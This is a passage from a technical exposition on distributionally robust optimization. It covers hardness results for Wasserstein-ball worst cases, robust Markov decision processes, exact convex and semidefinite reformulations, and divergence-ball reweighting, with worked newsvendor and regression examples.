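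A different construction by Hanasusanto and Kuhn covers them. Suppose there is one data point, at 0, and no first-stage decision. The second stage minimizes the sum of the components of y subject to y ≥ Mz and y ≥ −Mz for a square matrix M, so the loss is the sum of the absolute values of the components of Mz. Let L be the largest loss at distance 1 from the origin. Multiplying z by a positive number multiplies the loss by the same number, so the loss at any z is at most L times its distance from the origin. The expected loss is therefore at most L times the average distance moved, which is at most Lr. Moving all the mass a distance r in the worst direction attains this bound, so the worst case is Lr.

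Each absolute value is the larger of a number and its negative, so a sum of m absolute values is the largest of 2^m signed sums. With Euclidean distance, L is the length of the longest vector that can be made by adding the rows of M, each with a plus or minus sign. Suppose M has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). The signs (+, +) give (3, 3), with length 4.24, and the signs (+, −) give (1, −1), with length 1.41. The other two choices reverse these vectors without changing their lengths, so L is 4.24. This is easy to compute with two rows, but the problem is NP-hard for general M.

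The difficulty depends on how distance is measured. The distance between two points can be the s-norm of their difference, which is the s-th root of the sum of the s-th powers of the absolute differences between their coordinates. (The papers call this exponent p, but here p is the order of the Wasserstein distance.) Hanasusanto and Kuhn's theorem covers every s above 1, with a type-1 ball and the whole space as support. When s = 1, the worst direction is always along a single axis, so it is enough to add up the absolute values in each column of M and take the largest total, which is 3 in the example. Under the same assumptions, the whole two-stage problem then becomes a linear program.

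Similar results exist for other kinds of ball. In *Tractable Reformulations of Distributionally Robust Two-stage Stochastic Programs with ∞−Wasserstein Distance*, Xie (2019) studied balls in which no mass may move farther than r. When the uncertain part of the constraints can take any value, evaluating the worst case over such a ball is NP-hard for every positive radius and every s above 1, even with one data point. Gao and Kleywegt stated NP-hardness for type-2 balls with Euclidean distance. Their support is also the whole space, so the hardness does not come from a boundary of the support.

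*Moment Relaxations for Data-Driven Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhang and Zhong, 2025) summarizes Xie's theorem as covering Wasserstein balls of every order p > 1. Xie's theorem is about the type-∞ ball, and its p is the exponent of the norm. The broader statement is still true, because the argument with Lr above works for every order of ball and every positive radius.

The best robust decision can sometimes be found even when the worst-case value is hard to compute. For type-1 balls with uncertainty only in the constraints, Wang, You and colleagues (2020), in *Second-order Conic Programming Approach for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Two-stage Linear Programs*, traced the NP-hardness to the step that computes L for a general two-stage loss by maximizing a norm over a polyhedron. Byeon (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of Two-Stage Distributionally Robust Optimization*,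 considered the case where z is only added to the right-hand side and its support is the whole space or all nonnegative vectors. If the dual polyhedron is bounded, the worst case is the sample average plus rL, and L does not depend on θ. The best robust decision is therefore the SAA decision, which can be found without knowing L, although the guaranteed cost still depends on L.

With type-2 balls, the added term depends on θ. Byeon solved the newsvendor for a single observed demand and found that the robust order is below that demand by (r/2)√(p/(p − c)), where p is the price and c is the cost, until the order reaches zero. With a price of 4, a cost of 1, an observed demand of 50 and r = 3, the order is about 48.3.

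### From a solved inner problem to a solved outer one

When the loss is convex in θ, an efficient method for the inner problem gives an efficient method for the whole problem. The inner method provides a separation oracle for the convex set of pairs (θ, t) for which the worst-case loss of θ is at most t. A separation oracle takes a trial point and either confirms that it is in the set or returns a plane that separates the point from the set.

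Solving the inner problem supplies the plane. Let Q be the worst distribution for a trial decision θ₀, v₀ the expected loss it gives, and g the slope (a subgradient) of the expected loss under Q at θ₀. For any other decision θ, the worst case is at least the expected loss under Q, and convexity puts that above the tangent line:

$$\max_{Q'\in\,\mathcal U}\mathbb E_{Q'}[\ell(\theta,z)]\;\ge\;\mathbb E_{Q}[\ell(\theta,z)]\;\ge\;v_0+g^\top(\theta-\theta_0).$$

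Any decision better than θ₀ must lie where the last term is negative.

Suppose the newsvendor with recorded demands 20, 30, 40, 50 and 80 tries an order of 60, with a chi-squared ball of τ = 0.04. The worst distribution raises the weight on the day with demand 20 to 25.7% and lowers the weight on the day with demand 80 to 14.3%, giving an expected profit of 88.7. Under these weights, one more paper costs 1 and sells for 4 with probability 14.3%, so it lowers expected profit by 0.43. This one calculation shows that every order above 60 has a lower worst-case expected profit than 60 does. It also shows that an order below 60 has a worst-case expected profit of at most 88.7 plus 0.43 for each paper fewer. At 50 papers that limit is 93.0, and the exact worst case is 92.7.

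With one decision variable, such cuts shrink an interval. With n variables, the ellipsoid method shrinks an ellipsoid that always contains the best decision. Each step tests the center, cuts the ellipsoid through it, and encloses the remaining half in a new ellipsoid whose volume is smaller by a factor of at least e^(1/(2(n+1))). For n = 10, about 3,000 steps reduce the volume as much as shrinking every side a millionfold would. Other methods are faster in practice, but the ellipsoid method gives the cleanest theoretical guarantee. Grötschel, Lovász and Schrijver proved in 1981 that, for convex sets and under mild conditions, optimization and separation are equally hard up to polynomial factors.

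If the inner method finds only a local maximum, the cut is still valid, because the inequality above holds for every distribution in the ambiguity set. But v₀ may be far too low, as in the ring of four nodes, and the outer method may then settle on a decision whose true worst case is much higher than the calculated one.

### A hard outer problem with an easy inner one

Without convexity in θ, solving the inner problem may not help much. Markov decision processes, which describe a sequence of choices, are one example. At each step, the decision maker picks an action and incurs a cost, and the system moves from its current state to a new one with probabilities that depend on that state and the action. A policy gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. In the robust version, several models of the transition probabilities are plausible, and a policy's value is its highest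 expected total cost under any of them.

Li (2025), in *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, showed that finding the best policy is NP-hard even with only two transition models. Earlier hardness results had let the number of models grow with the problem. Evaluating a given policy is easy with two models, since it only requires solving two linear systems to get the expected cost under each model and taking the larger.

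The proof starts from the set-partition problem, which asks whether a list of whole numbers splits into two groups with equal sums. For the list 1, 2, 3, 4, the process has four steps, one for each number, and the decision maker picks action A or B at each step. Under the first model, A costs the number for that step and B costs nothing. Under the second model, the costs are swapped. A policy's total cost under the first model is therefore the sum of the numbers where it picks A, and under the second model it is the sum of the rest.

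| Numbers where the policy picks A | Cost under model 1 | Cost under model 2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 2, 4 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 1, 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The worst case is at least half the total, and it equals half if and only if the two groups have equal sums. Changing the 4 to 8 makes the total 14. No split then gives 7 and 7, and the best policy has a worst case of 8. A fast method for finding the best policy would therefore solve the set-partition problem, which is on Karp's list too.

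This version assumes that policies may not randomize. Tossing a fair coin at every step gives an expected cost of 5 under both models, with no need to find a partition. Li's construction for randomized policies adds a second choice to each step, which can cost one extra unit. Let a be the probability of the first action at the first choice and b the same at the second. The expected costs under the two models, added together, exceed the number for that step by

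$$ab+(1-a)(1-b).$$

This is zero only if a = 1 and b = 0, or a = 0 and b = 1, so only a deterministic policy can avoid the extra cost. With fair coins, the extra cost is ½ per step, which raises the worst case for the list 1, 2, 3, 4 from 5 to 6.

Gradient methods, which improve a policy by small steps, have global guarantees for ordinary Markov decision processes. Another of Li's examples shows why they can fail in the robust case. The decision maker picks a row and then a column of the cost table with rows (1, 0) and (−1, 1). Between the two choices, the process displays a label for the row, but one of the two models swaps the labels. The policy can depend only on the label, so the column choice cannot reliably depend on the row. By symmetry, the best policy uses the same column rule for both labels.

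The first row with the second column costs 0, and the second row with the first column costs −1, which is the optimum. Changing only the row or only the column of the first pair raises the cost to 1. Let x be the probability of picking the second row. The lowest worst-case cost for a given x is min(x, 1 − 2x), because the second column gives x and the first gives 1 − 2x. This minimum rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1/3 at x = 1/3, then falls to −1 at x = 1. A gradient method that starts near x = 0 with the second column returns to a cost of 0 and never reaches −1.

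Gradient guarantees would hold again if every policy had a unique worst model. Li proved that, with a finite set of models, this condition holds only if the same model is worst for every policy, and the robust problem is then the ordinary problem for that model.

### Rectangular ambiguity sets

Dynamic programming solves an ordinary Markov decision process from the last step backward, since the best action in a state depends only on the best costs from the next states onward. With two fixed models this breaks down, because the worst model for the whole sequence links what happens at one step to what happens at all the others. An ambiguity set is rectangular when the worst transition probabilities can differ independently from state to state. For such sets the backward calculation works again:

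$$V_t(s)=\min_{\pi}\max_{P\in\mathcal P}\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\Big[c_t(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{t+1}(s')\Big].$$

Here V_t(s) is the best guaranteed cost from state s onward and π(a|s) is the probability of action a.

Making the set rectangular changes the problem. In the set-partition example, the adversary can then switch models at every step so that every number is added to the total. Every policy without randomization therefore has a worst case of 10, however it partitions the numbers. A policy that chooses by fair coin flips has a worst case of 5, because each number is added with probability one half whichever model applies. The backward calculation is easy partly because the adversary is stronger, and a modeler who believes that one unknown model holds throughout may find the answer too cautious.

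Li also describes a dynamic formulation, developed with Alexander Shapiro, in which an adversary may choose a model at each state based on the history so far. The backward equations then hold for any compact set of models, rectangular or not. If the set is also convex and has a separation oracle, computing an optimal policy takes polynomial time.

### What NP-hardness does not rule out

The instances a modeler meets may be easy even if the class as a whole is NP-hard. Set partition, for example, is hard only when the numbers in the input are very large. It is not strongly NP-hard, which would require it to stay hard even when all the numbers are small. With 100 numbers of at most 1,000 each, the total is at most 100,000, so a table of about ten million entries can record which sums are reachable.

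A problem that is hard to solve exactly may still be easy to approximate. For Max-Cut, Goemans and Williamson found a polynomial-time randomized method in 1995 whose average cut has at least 87.8% of the largest possible weight. For the quadratic loss on the cube, this method gives a distribution in the ambiguity set whose expected loss is close to the worst case, and an upper bound on the worst case that is at most about 1.14 times its true value.

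For two-stage problems with type-2 balls, Hanasusanto and Kuhn tested a semidefinite program (a convex problem over matrices) that gives an upper bound on the worst case. They drew 100 random instances of each size, with a loss made up of a few positive parts on a cube. The average gap to the exact answer was below 4% at every size where the solver finished any instances. An older method, which restricts the corrective action to quadratic functions of z, had average gaps above 100% on many of the larger problems. They used few positive parts so that they could also compute the exact answer, which probably made the instances easier than usual.

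Zhang and Zhong proved that, under conditions that include a bounded dual polyhedron, their polynomial-size relaxations produce decisions whose worst-case cost exceeds the best possible by at most a constant times the radius r. This is consistent with NP-hardness at every positive radius, because the hardness concerns computing the exact value. The gap shrinks with r, and a modeler with more data would choose a smaller r.

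The time an exact search takes grows mainly with the dimension of z. For fixed θ and λ, the searches in the Wasserstein dual are independent, so doubling the number of data points doubles the number of searches, which can run in parallel. But each added dimension can double the number of corners in every search. A grid with 100 values per coordinate has 100 points in one dimension and 10²⁰ in ten. Several of the hardness proofs above use a single data point, so the problem can be hard even when the sample is small.

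Even polynomial-time approximations can become slow as the problem grows. In Hanasusanto and Kuhn's tests with 64 uncertain quantities, going from 5 to 10 data points raised the average solution time from about 23 to 52 minutes. With 5 data points, going from 32 to 64 uncertain quantities raised it from 42 seconds to 23 minutes, a factor of 33. With 64 uncertain quantities and 80 data points, the solver finished only one of the 100 instances. For smooth losses, a large enough λ can make the penalized search concave, but it corresponds to a smaller radius.

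### Comparison with expectations and sample averages

The problem that DRO replaces can be hard too. Consider the loss max(b − aᵀz, 0) with positive coefficients a₁, …, a_m and z uniform on the cube [0, 1]^m. Its exact expectation is

$$\frac{1}{(m+1)!\,a_1\cdots a_m}\sum_{S}(-1)^{|S|}\max\Big(b-\sum_{k\in S}a_k,\;0\Big)^{m+1},$$

where S runs over all subsets of the coordinates. For a = (1, 1) and b = 1.5, the empty set contributes 3.375, the two single coordinates subtract 0.125 each, and the result is 3.125/6, or about 0.52. In 50 dimensions the formula has about 10¹⁵ terms, and the #P-hardness that Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn point out means that no formula is likely to be quick in every case.

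The worst case of the same loss is much easier to compute. The loss is the larger of two linear functions, and for a type-1 ball of radius r around the sample, with the whole space as support, the worst case is the sample average plus r times the dual norm of a. In the example, with Euclidean distance, the added term is 1.41r. If the support is the cube, the worst case can be found by solving a small convex program.

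SAA avoids the integral because it needs only N evaluations of the loss. The earlier Hoeffding figure of 738 draws for an error of 0.1 holds in any dimension. Random draws are much less useful for finding a maximum. On a ring of 40 nodes with unit weights, the largest cut is 40, and only two of the roughly 10¹² corners reach it. A random corner cuts 20 links on average, and the best of 738 random corners typically cuts about 30.

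| Loss on a cube | Exact expectation, uniform z | Sample average | Highest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One positive part, max(b − aᵀz, 0) | #P-hard | N evaluations | One corner to check |
| Sum of many positive parts | #P-hard | N evaluations | Strongly NP-hard |

Hanasusanto and Kuhn give both hardness results for the sum. The last column shows the worst case over a ball large enough to contain every distribution on the cube.

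If a two-stage problem has linear constraints on θ, and T(θ) and h(θ) are linear in θ, then SAA is a single linear program. It has one copy of the corrective action y for each data point, so its size grows in proportion to N. Adding a Wasserstein ball of any positive radius can make the same problem NP-hard.

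## Losses and distribution sets with exact convex reformulations

Most of the hardness results so far came from having to compute the supremum over z of ℓ(θ,z) − λd(z, zᵢ)^p in the Wasserstein dual at every data point zᵢ. When a norm defines the distance, the penalty term is concave in z, so a convex solver can compute the supremum if the loss is also concave in z and the support 𝒵 is convex. A loss that is the maximum of K concave functions is nearly as easy, because the supremum is the largest of K suprema that can be computed separately. The newsvendor loss is the maximum of two linear functions, so each data point requires solving two easy problems. Two-stage losses have the same form, but they can have too many pieces to list.

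Quadratic structure also helps because a single matrix condition determines whether one quadratic function lies above another everywhere, even if neither is concave. For a convex loss on the whole space, the worst-case increase in expected loss over a type-1 Wasserstein ball depends only on the ball's radius and the loss's steepest slope.

The resulting problems belong to a few standard classes. A linear program has a linear objective and linear constraints. A second-order cone program can also limit the Euclidean length of vectors that depend linearly on the unknowns. A semidefinite program can require a symmetric matrix A, with entries linear in the unknowns, to be positive semidefinite, meaning that xᵀAx ≥ 0 for every x. All three are tractable, but semidefinite programs are usually the slowest to solve.

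| Loss as a function of z | Ambiguity set | Support | Resulting problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum of K linear functions | Type-1 Wasserstein, 1-norm or ∞-norm | Polytope | Linear program |
| Maximum of K linear functions | Type-1 Wasserstein, Euclidean | Polytope | Second-order cone program |
| Maximum of K concave functions | Type-1 Wasserstein, any norm | Closed convex set | Finite convex program |
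| 1 outside a polytope, 0 inside | Type-1 Wasserstein, 1-norm or ∞-norm | Polytope | Linear program for fixed θ |
| Convex, steepest slope L | Type-1 Wasserstein, any norm | Whole space | Sample average plus rL |
| Maximum of J quadratics | Type-2 Wasserstein, Euclidean | Whole space | Semidefinite program, NJ matrices |
| Maximum of J quadratics | Known mean and covariance | Whole space or ellipsoid | Semidefinite program, J matrices |

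### Finitely many concave pieces

The main result for Wasserstein balls is a theorem by Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn. Suppose 𝒵 is closed and convex, and the loss is the maximum of ℓ₁, …, ℓ_K, each concave and upper semicontinuous (its values near a point never approach anything higher than its value at that point). Then, for every radius, the worst case over a type-1 ball around the sample is the optimal value of a finite convex program.

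The proof gives each data point a variable sᵢ that bounds its supremum from above. The dual becomes the minimization of λr plus the average of the sᵢ, subject to

$$\ell_k(z)-\lambda\|z-z_i\|\le s_i\quad\text{for every } z\in\mathcal Z,$$

for all i and k. Each of these is still an infinite family of constraints, one for every z. The next step replaces the cone λ‖z − zᵢ‖ by a plane vᵀ(z − zᵢ) that lies below it. A plane does so exactly when ‖v‖\* ≤ λ, where the dual norm ‖v‖\* is the largest value of vᵀu over vectors u of length 1. Subtracting the plane in place of the cone gives an upper bound on the supremum. For a concave ℓ_k, a minimax theorem guarantees that some v makes the bound exact, so v can simply join the unknowns. What remains is the supremum of a concave function minus a linear one. This is a conjugate function, which is convex in v and has a known formula for many common pieces.

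Without concavity, the program still gives a possibly loose upper bound. Kuhn and colleagues describe a later extension to any transport cost that is convex in the destination, which includes type-2 balls. When M convex inequalities describe the support, the program has on the order of NKM variables and NK constraints.

The pieces may take the value −∞, so the reformulation can also compute worst-case probabilities. In the earlier example, a bad day had a demand of 35 or less. The loss that equals 1 on bad days and 0 otherwise is the maximum of two concave functions, the constant 0 and a function that is 1 up to 35 and −∞ beyond. At λ = 1/15, the suprema for the five recorded demands are 1, 1, 2/3, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.533, and adding λr = 0.2 gives the worst-case probability of 73% again.

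That calculation holds the decision θ fixed. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn note that the combined problem is no longer convex if the polytope depends on θ. It is also nonconvex when the loss is a minimum of linear functions whose coefficients depend on θ.

### The linear program for a piecewise-linear loss

Let the pieces be a_kᵀz + b_k and let the support be the polytope Cz ≤ g, described by M inequalities. For data point i and piece k, put a price γ ≥ 0 on each support inequality and write z = zᵢ + u. The quantity to maximize becomes

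$$b_k+a_k^\top z_i+\gamma^\top(g-Cz_i)+(a_k-C^\top\gamma)^\top u-\lambda\|u\|.$$

The last two terms have supremum 0 over u if the dual norm of a_k − Cᵀγ is at most λ, and otherwise they grow without limit. The worst case is therefore

$$\min_{\lambda,\,s,\,\gamma\ge0}\;\lambda r+\frac1N\sum_i s_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad
\begin{aligned}
&b_k+a_k^\top z_i+\gamma_{ik}^\top(g-Cz_i)\le s_i,\\
&\|C^\top\gamma_{ik}-a_k\|_*\le\lambda,
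\end{aligned}$$

for all i and k. If a_k and b_k are linear in θ and the allowed decisions form a convex set, θ can join the unknowns and the problem remains convex.

The program has 1 + N + NKM variables, NK linear inequalities and NK norm constraints. If the distance is the 1-norm, the dual norm is the largest absolute component, so each norm constraint becomes 2m linear inequalities for an m-dimensional z. If the distance is the ∞-norm, the dual norm is the 1-norm, and the norm constraints also become linear after adding a few variables. Euclidean distance gives second-order cone constraints.

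Portfolio choice shows the size. Let θ be the shares of wealth in 30 assets and z their returns, and let the objective be the expected loss plus ρ times the CVaR, the average loss over the worst fraction α of cases. With one extra variable t, the loss has two pieces:

$$\max\Big\{-\theta^\top z+\rho t,\;\;-\Big(1+\frac{\rho}{\alpha}\Big)\theta^\top z+\rho\Big(1-\frac1\alpha\Big)t\Big\}.$$

With 300 observations and 30 support inequalities stating that no asset can lose more than its full value, the program has 18,332 variables and, with 1-norm distance, about 36,600 inequalities besides sign conditions. SAA has 331 variables and 600 such inequalities. These counts do not depend on r.

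The support inequalities matter only if the ball is large enough to reach the boundary. In the newsvendor example with an order of 50 and nonnegative demand, the worst-case loss rises by 4 per unit of r until r = 28, when the four days with demands of at most 50 have all moved to zero demand. Only the day with demand 80 is then left to move, and the rate drops to 2.5. At r = 44 all the mass is at zero and the loss is 50, whereas the formula that ignores the support would give 74.

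A loss with many pieces sometimes still has a small reformulation. If a shop sells 30 products, each with a two-piece newsvendor loss, the total loss has 2³⁰ pieces. But if the distance between two demand vectors is the sum of the distances for the separate products, the search over z splits into 30 independent searches. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn used this to reduce the size of the reformulation from order N·2³⁰ to order N·2·30. The sums of positive parts that made two-stage problems hard do not split this way, because their terms share the same uncertain quantities.

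### Quadratic losses and known moments

The quadratic zᵀAz + 2bᵀz + c is nonnegative for every z exactly when the block matrix [A b; bᵀ c] is positive semidefinite. The exact reformulations for moment sets and type-2 Wasserstein balls both use this fact.

For a known mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, the dual from the earlier section looks for the quadratic w₀ + wᵀz + zᵀWz above the loss with the smallest expectation. If the loss is the maximum of J quadratics zᵀQⱼz + 2qⱼᵀz + cⱼ and the support is the whole space, "above the loss" becomes J matrix conditions:

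$$\begin{pmatrix}W-Q_j & \tfrac12 w-q_j\\[2pt] (\tfrac12 w-q_j)^\top & w_0-c_j\end{pmatrix}\succeq0.$$

The objective w₀ + wᵀμ + tr(W(Σ + μμᵀ)) is linear in the unknowns. Strong duality holds if Σ is positive definite. Scarf's newsvendor solution is the one-dimensional case with J = 2, where both 2 × 2 matrices have determinant zero because the quadratic touches both pieces of the loss.

The problem changes little with Delage and Ye's set and is still a semidefinite program. The set's upper limit on the covariance requires W to be positive semidefinite, and its ellipsoid for the mean adds the Euclidean norm of a vector to the objective.

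The reformulation also extends to an ellipsoidal support, by a 1971 result called the S-lemma. Let f and g be quadratics, with g negative somewhere. Then f is nonnegative wherever g ≤ 0 exactly when f + αg is nonnegative everywhere for some α ≥ 0. Neither function has to be convex. Kuhn and colleagues use the lemma to add one multiplier α per piece. It covers only one quadratic constraint, but the cube in the Max-Cut proof needs m of them, zᵢ² ≤ 1 for each coordinate. With several constraints, multipliers still give an upper bound, but it can be larger than the exact value.

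For a type-2 ball with Euclidean distance and no support restriction, sᵢ + λ‖z − zᵢ‖² minus each piece must be nonnegative for every z. That gives one matrix condition per data point and piece. With a single quadratic piece, matrix conditions are unnecessary. Let Q be its matrix and gᵢ the gradient of the loss in z at zᵢ. For any λ above the largest eigenvalue of Q, the dual objective is

$$\lambda r^2+\frac1N\sum_i\Big[\ell(\theta,z_i)+\tfrac14\,g_i^\top(\lambda I-Q)^{-1}g_i\Big].$$

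The formula depends on the sample only through the average loss and the average of gᵢgᵢᵀ. So after one pass over the data and one eigenvalue computation, only a one-dimensional search over λ remains. For the earlier example with loss z² and data 0 and 2, the formula gives λ + 2 + 2/(λ − 1), as before.

### When robustness is a slope penalty

Let L be the Lipschitz constant of the loss in z, the largest ratio of a change in loss to the distance moved. No transport plan with an average distance of r can raise the expected loss by more than rL. If the loss is convex and 𝒵 is the whole space, the type-1 worst case attains this limit:

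$$\sup_{W_1(Q,\hat P)\le r}\mathbb E_Q[\ell(\theta,z)]=\frac1N\sum_i\ell(\theta,z_i)+r\,L(\theta),$$

where P̂ is the empirical distribution. To see why, move a small fraction q of the mass a distance r/q in the direction of steepest ascent. A convex loss never flattens out in that direction, so the expected loss rises by nearly rL when q is small. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn proved this identity for the empirical distribution, and Kuhn and colleagues give it for general reference distributions. If the support is smaller than the whole space, the right side is still an upper bound.

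The formula replaces the whole linear program with one extra term, whatever the sample size, but we still have to compute L(θ). For a maximum of K linear functions, L(θ) is the largest of the K dual norms ‖a_k‖\*. For general two-stage losses, computing L(θ) is what made the problem NP-hard.

In linear regression with absolute errors, a data point z = (x, y) has features x and a target y, and the loss is |y − θᵀx|. This is the absolute value of a linear function of z with coefficient vector (−θ, 1), so

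$$L(\theta)=\|(-\theta,1)\|_*.$$

With ∞-norm distance the penalty is r(‖θ‖₁ + 1), the lasso penalty plus a constant. With Euclidean distance it is r√(‖θ‖₂² + 1). If only the features may move, it is r‖θ‖\*. An intercept is not penalized because it multiplies no feature. The radius r therefore acts as the regularization weight, and it also measures how far the data may be off on average.

Take the three points (1, 3), (2, 4) and (2, 2) and the model y = θx. SAA chooses θ = 2, with an average absolute error of 1. At θ = 1 the average is 1.33. If only x may move and r = 0.5, the robust objective is 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 at θ = 2 and 1.33 + 0.5 = 1.83 at θ = 1. DRO chooses the smaller slope because errors in x then change the prediction less.

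For portfolios on the whole space, the penalty is r(1 + ρ/α)‖θ‖\*, which is 21r‖θ‖\* when ρ = 1 and α = 5%. Under Euclidean distance, the norm is smallest when all the shares are equal, so a large radius pushes the investor toward an equally weighted portfolio. Under ∞-norm distance, the dual norm is the sum of the shares, which is always 1, so the robust portfolio is the SAA portfolio for every r.

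### An example where only the reported value changes

Suppose we want to choose a number θ close to an unknown z, with loss |z − θ|, and the data are 1, 2 and 6. The SAA solution is the median, 2, with an average loss of (1 + 0 + 4)/3 ≈ 1.67. For every θ, the loss has slope 1 or −1 in z, so a type-1 Wasserstein ball of radius 0.5 adds 0.5 to the objective.

| Decision θ | Sample average | Worst case, r = 0.5 |
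|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.50 |
| 2 | 1.67 | 2.17 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 2.50 |

DRO also gives the decision 2, and only the reported value rises, from 1.67 to 2.17. One worst-case distribution moves only the point 6, to 7.5, and another moves every point half a unit away from 2. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, who credit Vishal Gupta with the observation, suggest that this agreement between DRO and SAA may explain why SAA does surprisingly well on new data in problems such as the newsvendor. Alternatively, the type-1 ball may be uninformative for such losses, since it does not separate decisions that would perform differently under plausible errors.

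A bounded support can break the tie. If z must lie between 1 and 6, a ball of radius 5 contains every distribution on that interval. The best decision is then the midpoint, 3.5, with a worst-case loss of 2.5.

### Which losses reduce to one dimension

The slope penalty is one instance of a broader simplification, which replaces the N data vectors with their N losses and looks for the worst case in a Wasserstein ball around those numbers, with radius r times a constant. If the loss is Lipschitz and the constant is L, this one-dimensional worst case is an upper bound on the original worst-case expected loss. *When Wasserstein DRO Reduces Exactly* (Huang, Li and Mao, 2025) characterizes when the two values are equal on the whole space, for every reference distribution and radius.

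Which losses qualify depends on the order of the ball. For type-1 balls and coherent risk measures, a family that includes the expectation and CVaR, a convex loss qualifies exactly when it is Lipschitz. Some nonconvex losses also qualify, provided they keep their steepest slope over arbitrarily long distances in some direction. The W-shaped loss ||z| − 1| qualifies, but sin z does not, because it never exceeds 1 however far the probability mass moves.

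For type-p balls with p > 1, long moves use up too much of the radius, so the slope of the loss near each data point matters. The reduction then requires that, from every point and for every distance ε, some move of length ε raises the loss by exactly Lε. Huang and colleagues prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient if the reduction must hold for all monotone risk measures, those that never fall when losses rise. A convex loss meets the condition only if it is a maximum of linear functions whose slopes all have the same dual norm. The absolute loss qualifies, so a type-2 ball of radius 0.5 also gives 2.17 in the example above.

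The newsvendor loss has slopes of −4 and 0 and fails the condition. For an order of 50 and r = 3, the day with demand 80 is on the flat part, and moving it below 50 would use too much of the transport budget. The type-2 worst-case profit is 91.3, compared with 90 for type-1. This gap depends on how many days fall on the flat part, and therefore on the order, which is why Byeon's type-2 robust order could differ from the SAA order.

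Squared errors have their own version. Suppose f is a nonnegative loss with steepest slope L, and apply the triangle inequality to the root mean square of f. A type-2 ball can raise this root mean square by at most rL. Reaching the limit means moving each point so that its loss grows in proportion to its current value, and points with zero loss can stay where they are. In regression with squared errors, the robust objective is therefore

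$$\Big(\sqrt{\tfrac1N\textstyle\sum_i(y_i-\theta^\top x_i)^2}+r\,\|(-\theta,1)\|_*\Big)^2.$$

With loss z², data 0 and 2, and r = 1, the same rule gives (√2 + 1)² ≈ 5.83, which agrees with the dual calculation. Huang and colleagues show that, among nonnegative convex Lipschitz losses, this form of regularization is exact only for the positive part of a maximum of linear functions whose slopes have equal dual norm.

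For the same class of convex losses, the exact penalty for CVaR over the worst fraction α is rLα^(−1/p). At α = 5%, this is 20rL for a type-1 ball and 4.47rL for a type-2 ball, so the order of the ball can matter as much as its radius.

Classification is more restrictive if labels cannot change. A shift in the features that raises the classifier's score lowers the loss for points with one label and raises it for points with the other, so the score must be able to rise and fall at its maximum rate from every point. With Euclidean distance, only linear classifiers satisfy this.

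Another family of balls lies between type-1 and type-∞. Coherent Wasserstein metrics replace the average distance moved by a coherent risk measure of it, such as the average over the α of the mass that moves farthest. Since this lies between the average and the maximum distance, the worst case lies between those of the type-1 and type-∞ balls. For absolute loss the two ends coincide, so every ball in the family gives 2.17. They differ for a single data point at 0 with loss max(0, z − 1) and r = 0.5. The worst case is 0.5 for type-1, 0.25 for α = 1/2 and 0 for type-∞. The condition on the distance d holds if, for some t between 0 and r,

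$$t+\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb E[\max(d-t,0)]\le r.$$

For fixed t, this is an ordinary transport budget with a convex cost, so the concave-pieces theorem applies. The only additional step is a search over the scalar t.

### What exactness costs

The Wasserstein programs have one copy of their constraints for every data point, so their size grows in proportion to the sample size. Moment programs use only the estimated mean and covariance of the data, so they do not grow with the sample, but they also lose any other information a large sample contains.

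Semidefinite programs are limited instead by the dimension of z. The matrix W has 5,050 free entries when m = 100 and 500,500 when m = 1,000. Interior-point solvers, the standard choice, repeatedly solve a dense linear system with roughly one equation per unknown. At m = 1,000 that system has about 2.5 × 10¹¹ coefficients, which take up two terabytes in double precision. Type-2 balls with several quadratic pieces have both problems, since they need a matrix of size m + 1 for every data point and piece, or 2,000 matrices for 1,000 observations and two pieces.

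No row of the table gives a usable reformulation for a neural network's loss. Even a piecewise linear network has too many pieces to enumerate, and the steepest slope is hard to compute. Anyone training such a model has to approximate the Wasserstein worst case or choose an ambiguity set that only reweights the data.

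## Divergence balls: reweighting the data and training with stochastic gradients

The worst case over a restricted divergence ball depends on the data only through the N losses ℓ₁, …, ℓ_N at the current decision. Finding it is a convex problem over N weights, which is equally easy whether the losses come from a neural network or the newsvendor problem. The outer problem is harder because an exact method needs all N losses at every step, and N may be in the millions.

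### A worked example with five losses

Suppose the losses at some decision are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, with mean 3 and variance 2, and take the chi-squared ball with φ(t) = (t − 1)² and τ = 0.25. The worst case exceeds the mean by the average of (tᵢ − 1)(ℓᵢ − 3), where tᵢ is again the ratio of new to old weight. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality this average is at most √τ times the standard deviation, and it reaches that limit when tᵢ − 1 is proportional to ℓᵢ − 3. The weights are therefore 5.9%, 12.9%, 20%, 27.1% and 34.1%, and the worst case is

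$$3+\sqrt{0.25}\times\sqrt2\approx 3.71.$$

*Achieving First-Order Statistical Improvements in Data-Driven Optimization* (2026) states that the general formula, the mean plus √(τ × variance), holds as long as no weight reaches zero. In the example, the smallest ratio is 1 − √(2τ), so the formula fails when τ exceeds 0.5. It then allows a negative weight on the smallest loss and gives a value that is too high.

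| τ | Mean plus √τ standard deviations | Exact worst case | Losses with positive weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3.71 | 3.71 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4 |
| 1 | 4.41 | 4.37 | 3 |
| 2 | 5.00 | 4.72 | 2 |
| 4 | 5.83 | 5.00 | 1 |

At τ = 4, all the weight can go to the largest loss, which gives the unrestricted worst case of 5. The formula gives 5.83, which no reweighting can reach.

Minimizing the formula in training could also make good predictions worse. If the smallest loss rises from 1 to 2 and nothing else changes, the formula's value at τ = 1 falls from 4.41 to 4.37 because the losses are less spread out. The exact worst case stays at 4.37, and it can never fall when a loss rises.

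CVaR at α = 40% is the average of the two largest losses, 5 and 4, which is 4.5. It is also the largest weighted average of the losses when each weight is capped at 1/(αN), here 50%. The best weights give the cap to the largest loss, then to the next largest, until the weights sum to 100%. If αN is not a whole number, the last loss to receive weight gets what remains. At α = 50%, the cap is 40%, so the losses 5, 4 and 3 get weights of 40%, 40% and 20%, and the CVaR is 4.2.

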